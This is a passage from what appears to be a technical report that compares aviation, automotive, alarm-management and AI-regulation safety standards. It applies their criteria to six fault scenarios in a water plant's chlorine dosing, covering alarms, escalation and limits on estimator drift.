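Severity comes first in all of these standards. It sets the permitted probability of a failure in aviation, the priority of an alarm in a plant, and the A-to-D safety grade in a car.

Requirements also depend on how much time people have to respond. The FAA ranks alerts partly by how soon the crew must act, and Regulation 157 gives the driver ten seconds to take over. Sharma and Pursiainen apply the same reasoning to infrastructure. They reserve full automation for jobs where a person is too slow, such as balancing an electricity grid within milliseconds, and require human approval for decisions with serious consequences, such as how to restore service.

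The third consideration is whether the system has a safe state to go to. Regulation 157 normally treats a stopped car as safe enough, which is a reasonable default but has exceptions. Surve and colleagues describe how a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco stopped in October 2023 after hitting a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. It then pulled over, as programmed, with the pedestrian underneath. Pulling over is usually safer than staying in a traffic lane, but the car had lost track of the pedestrian, and remote staff could not intervene before it finished the manoeuvre.

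A warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. The alarm-management test is based on this principle, and the FAA applies it when it lets designers hold back an alert.

Finally, some rules require operators to be told when only a safety margin has been lost. The 1.25 factor for structures is the clearest example. This criterion sometimes conflicts with the previous one, since the operator may be unable to do anything about a lost spare.

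### Six faults at the water works

Suppose the plant has two dosing pumps, three learned estimators, daily laboratory samples, and a separate analyser that trips the pumps to a fixed high dose if chlorine falls to 0.5 mg/L. The criteria suggest these destinations.

| Fault | Harm so far | Time to act | Safe automatic response | Main destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pump stops and the spare is ready | None if the spare starts | Minutes | Start the spare | Automatic action |
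| Both pumps stop | Untreated water enters the outlet | Minutes | None that is always right | Alarm |
| The trip's analyser fails its self-test | None, but the trip is lost | Unknown | None needed yet | Status display |
| One estimator disagrees with the other two | None, but a spare is lost | Days or weeks | Use the middle reading | Maintenance notice |
| The display is 0.1 mg/L above the laboratory sample | Slightly low chlorine | 20 days until the trip | The trip, on day 25 | Maintenance notice |
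| One reading goes missing for a second | None | No limit | Hold the last reading | Log |

The first two faults look alike but need different treatment. If there is a spare pump, the machine can fix the problem faster than a person, and the operator only needs to see that the spare is running. If no pump is left, a machine could close the outlet valve within seconds, but cutting off the supply has its own dangers, so the plant should sound a loud alarm and let a person decide whether to close the valve.

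The analyser failure is the hardest to classify. A single low-priority alarm seems justified, followed by a display that stays on until the analyser works again. The plant has lost its last automatic defence, and the operator can respond in time by taking samples by hand every few hours. A strict reading of the alarm test might still rule out an alarm, because nothing is wrong with the water. Maintenance staff also need the message.

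A notice about the drift is enough on day 5, provided it has a deadline. If nobody deals with the notice, the gap reaches 0.3 mg/L on day 15 and the true level is down to 0.7. The software should then raise an alarm, because the operator now needs to switch to the fixed dose and find out why maintenance hasn't come. Most alarm systems can already escalate unanswered messages.

The missing reading should go in a log, but somebody should count such entries. One a week is harmless, but one an hour probably means the sensor or its wiring is failing, and the count should then trigger a maintenance notice.

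A different choice might be reasonable at another plant. A small plant with nobody on site at night has no operator to read a status display, so it would need either a phone call to someone on duty or more automatic action.

### Where the rules conflict

The sources conflict most directly over how noticeable a failure should be to operators. CISA and its partners want AI systems to "fail gracefully" without disrupting critical operations. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and the FAA requires an alert whenever the flight controls enter a mode that significantly degrades handling. A system can meet both aims if it keeps the plant running and alerts operators to the change. But an engineer who follows only the wording from CISA and its partners could build a fallback so smooth that nobody notices the failure or orders a repair.

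A second conflict concerns periodic checks. The FAA prefers continuous monitors, which are better for detecting a broken wire or a dead channel. For the chlorine estimator, however, the daily sample is a better safeguard than any monitor that relies on the estimator's own data. An independent analyser would provide continuous monitoring without relying on that data, although it could also drift.

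The EU's requirement that overseers be able to stop the system in a safe state also depends on such a state existing. At the water works, the stop control would need to switch the plant to a fixed dose or manual control.

The rules set few numerical limits on gradual drift. Under the FAA's limit, a part is either working or failed. ISO 26262 counts faults, and the alarm standards cover readings that cross a limit. The AI Act's requirement for consistent performance and the agencies' advice on drift are more relevant, but neither specifies how large an error may be or how long it may go unnoticed.

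A plant could set such a limit for itself by adapting the FAA's. It might count an error above 0.1 mg/L as a hidden failure and require that the rate of such failures, multiplied by the longest time one can stay hidden, not exceed 1 in 1,000. If the estimator starts to drift once every three years (1,095 days), daily sampling gives 1/1,095, just inside the limit, while weekly sampling gives 7/1,095, more than six times the limit. This calculation ignores noise in the samples, and the plant would have to get the three-year figure from its own calibration records.
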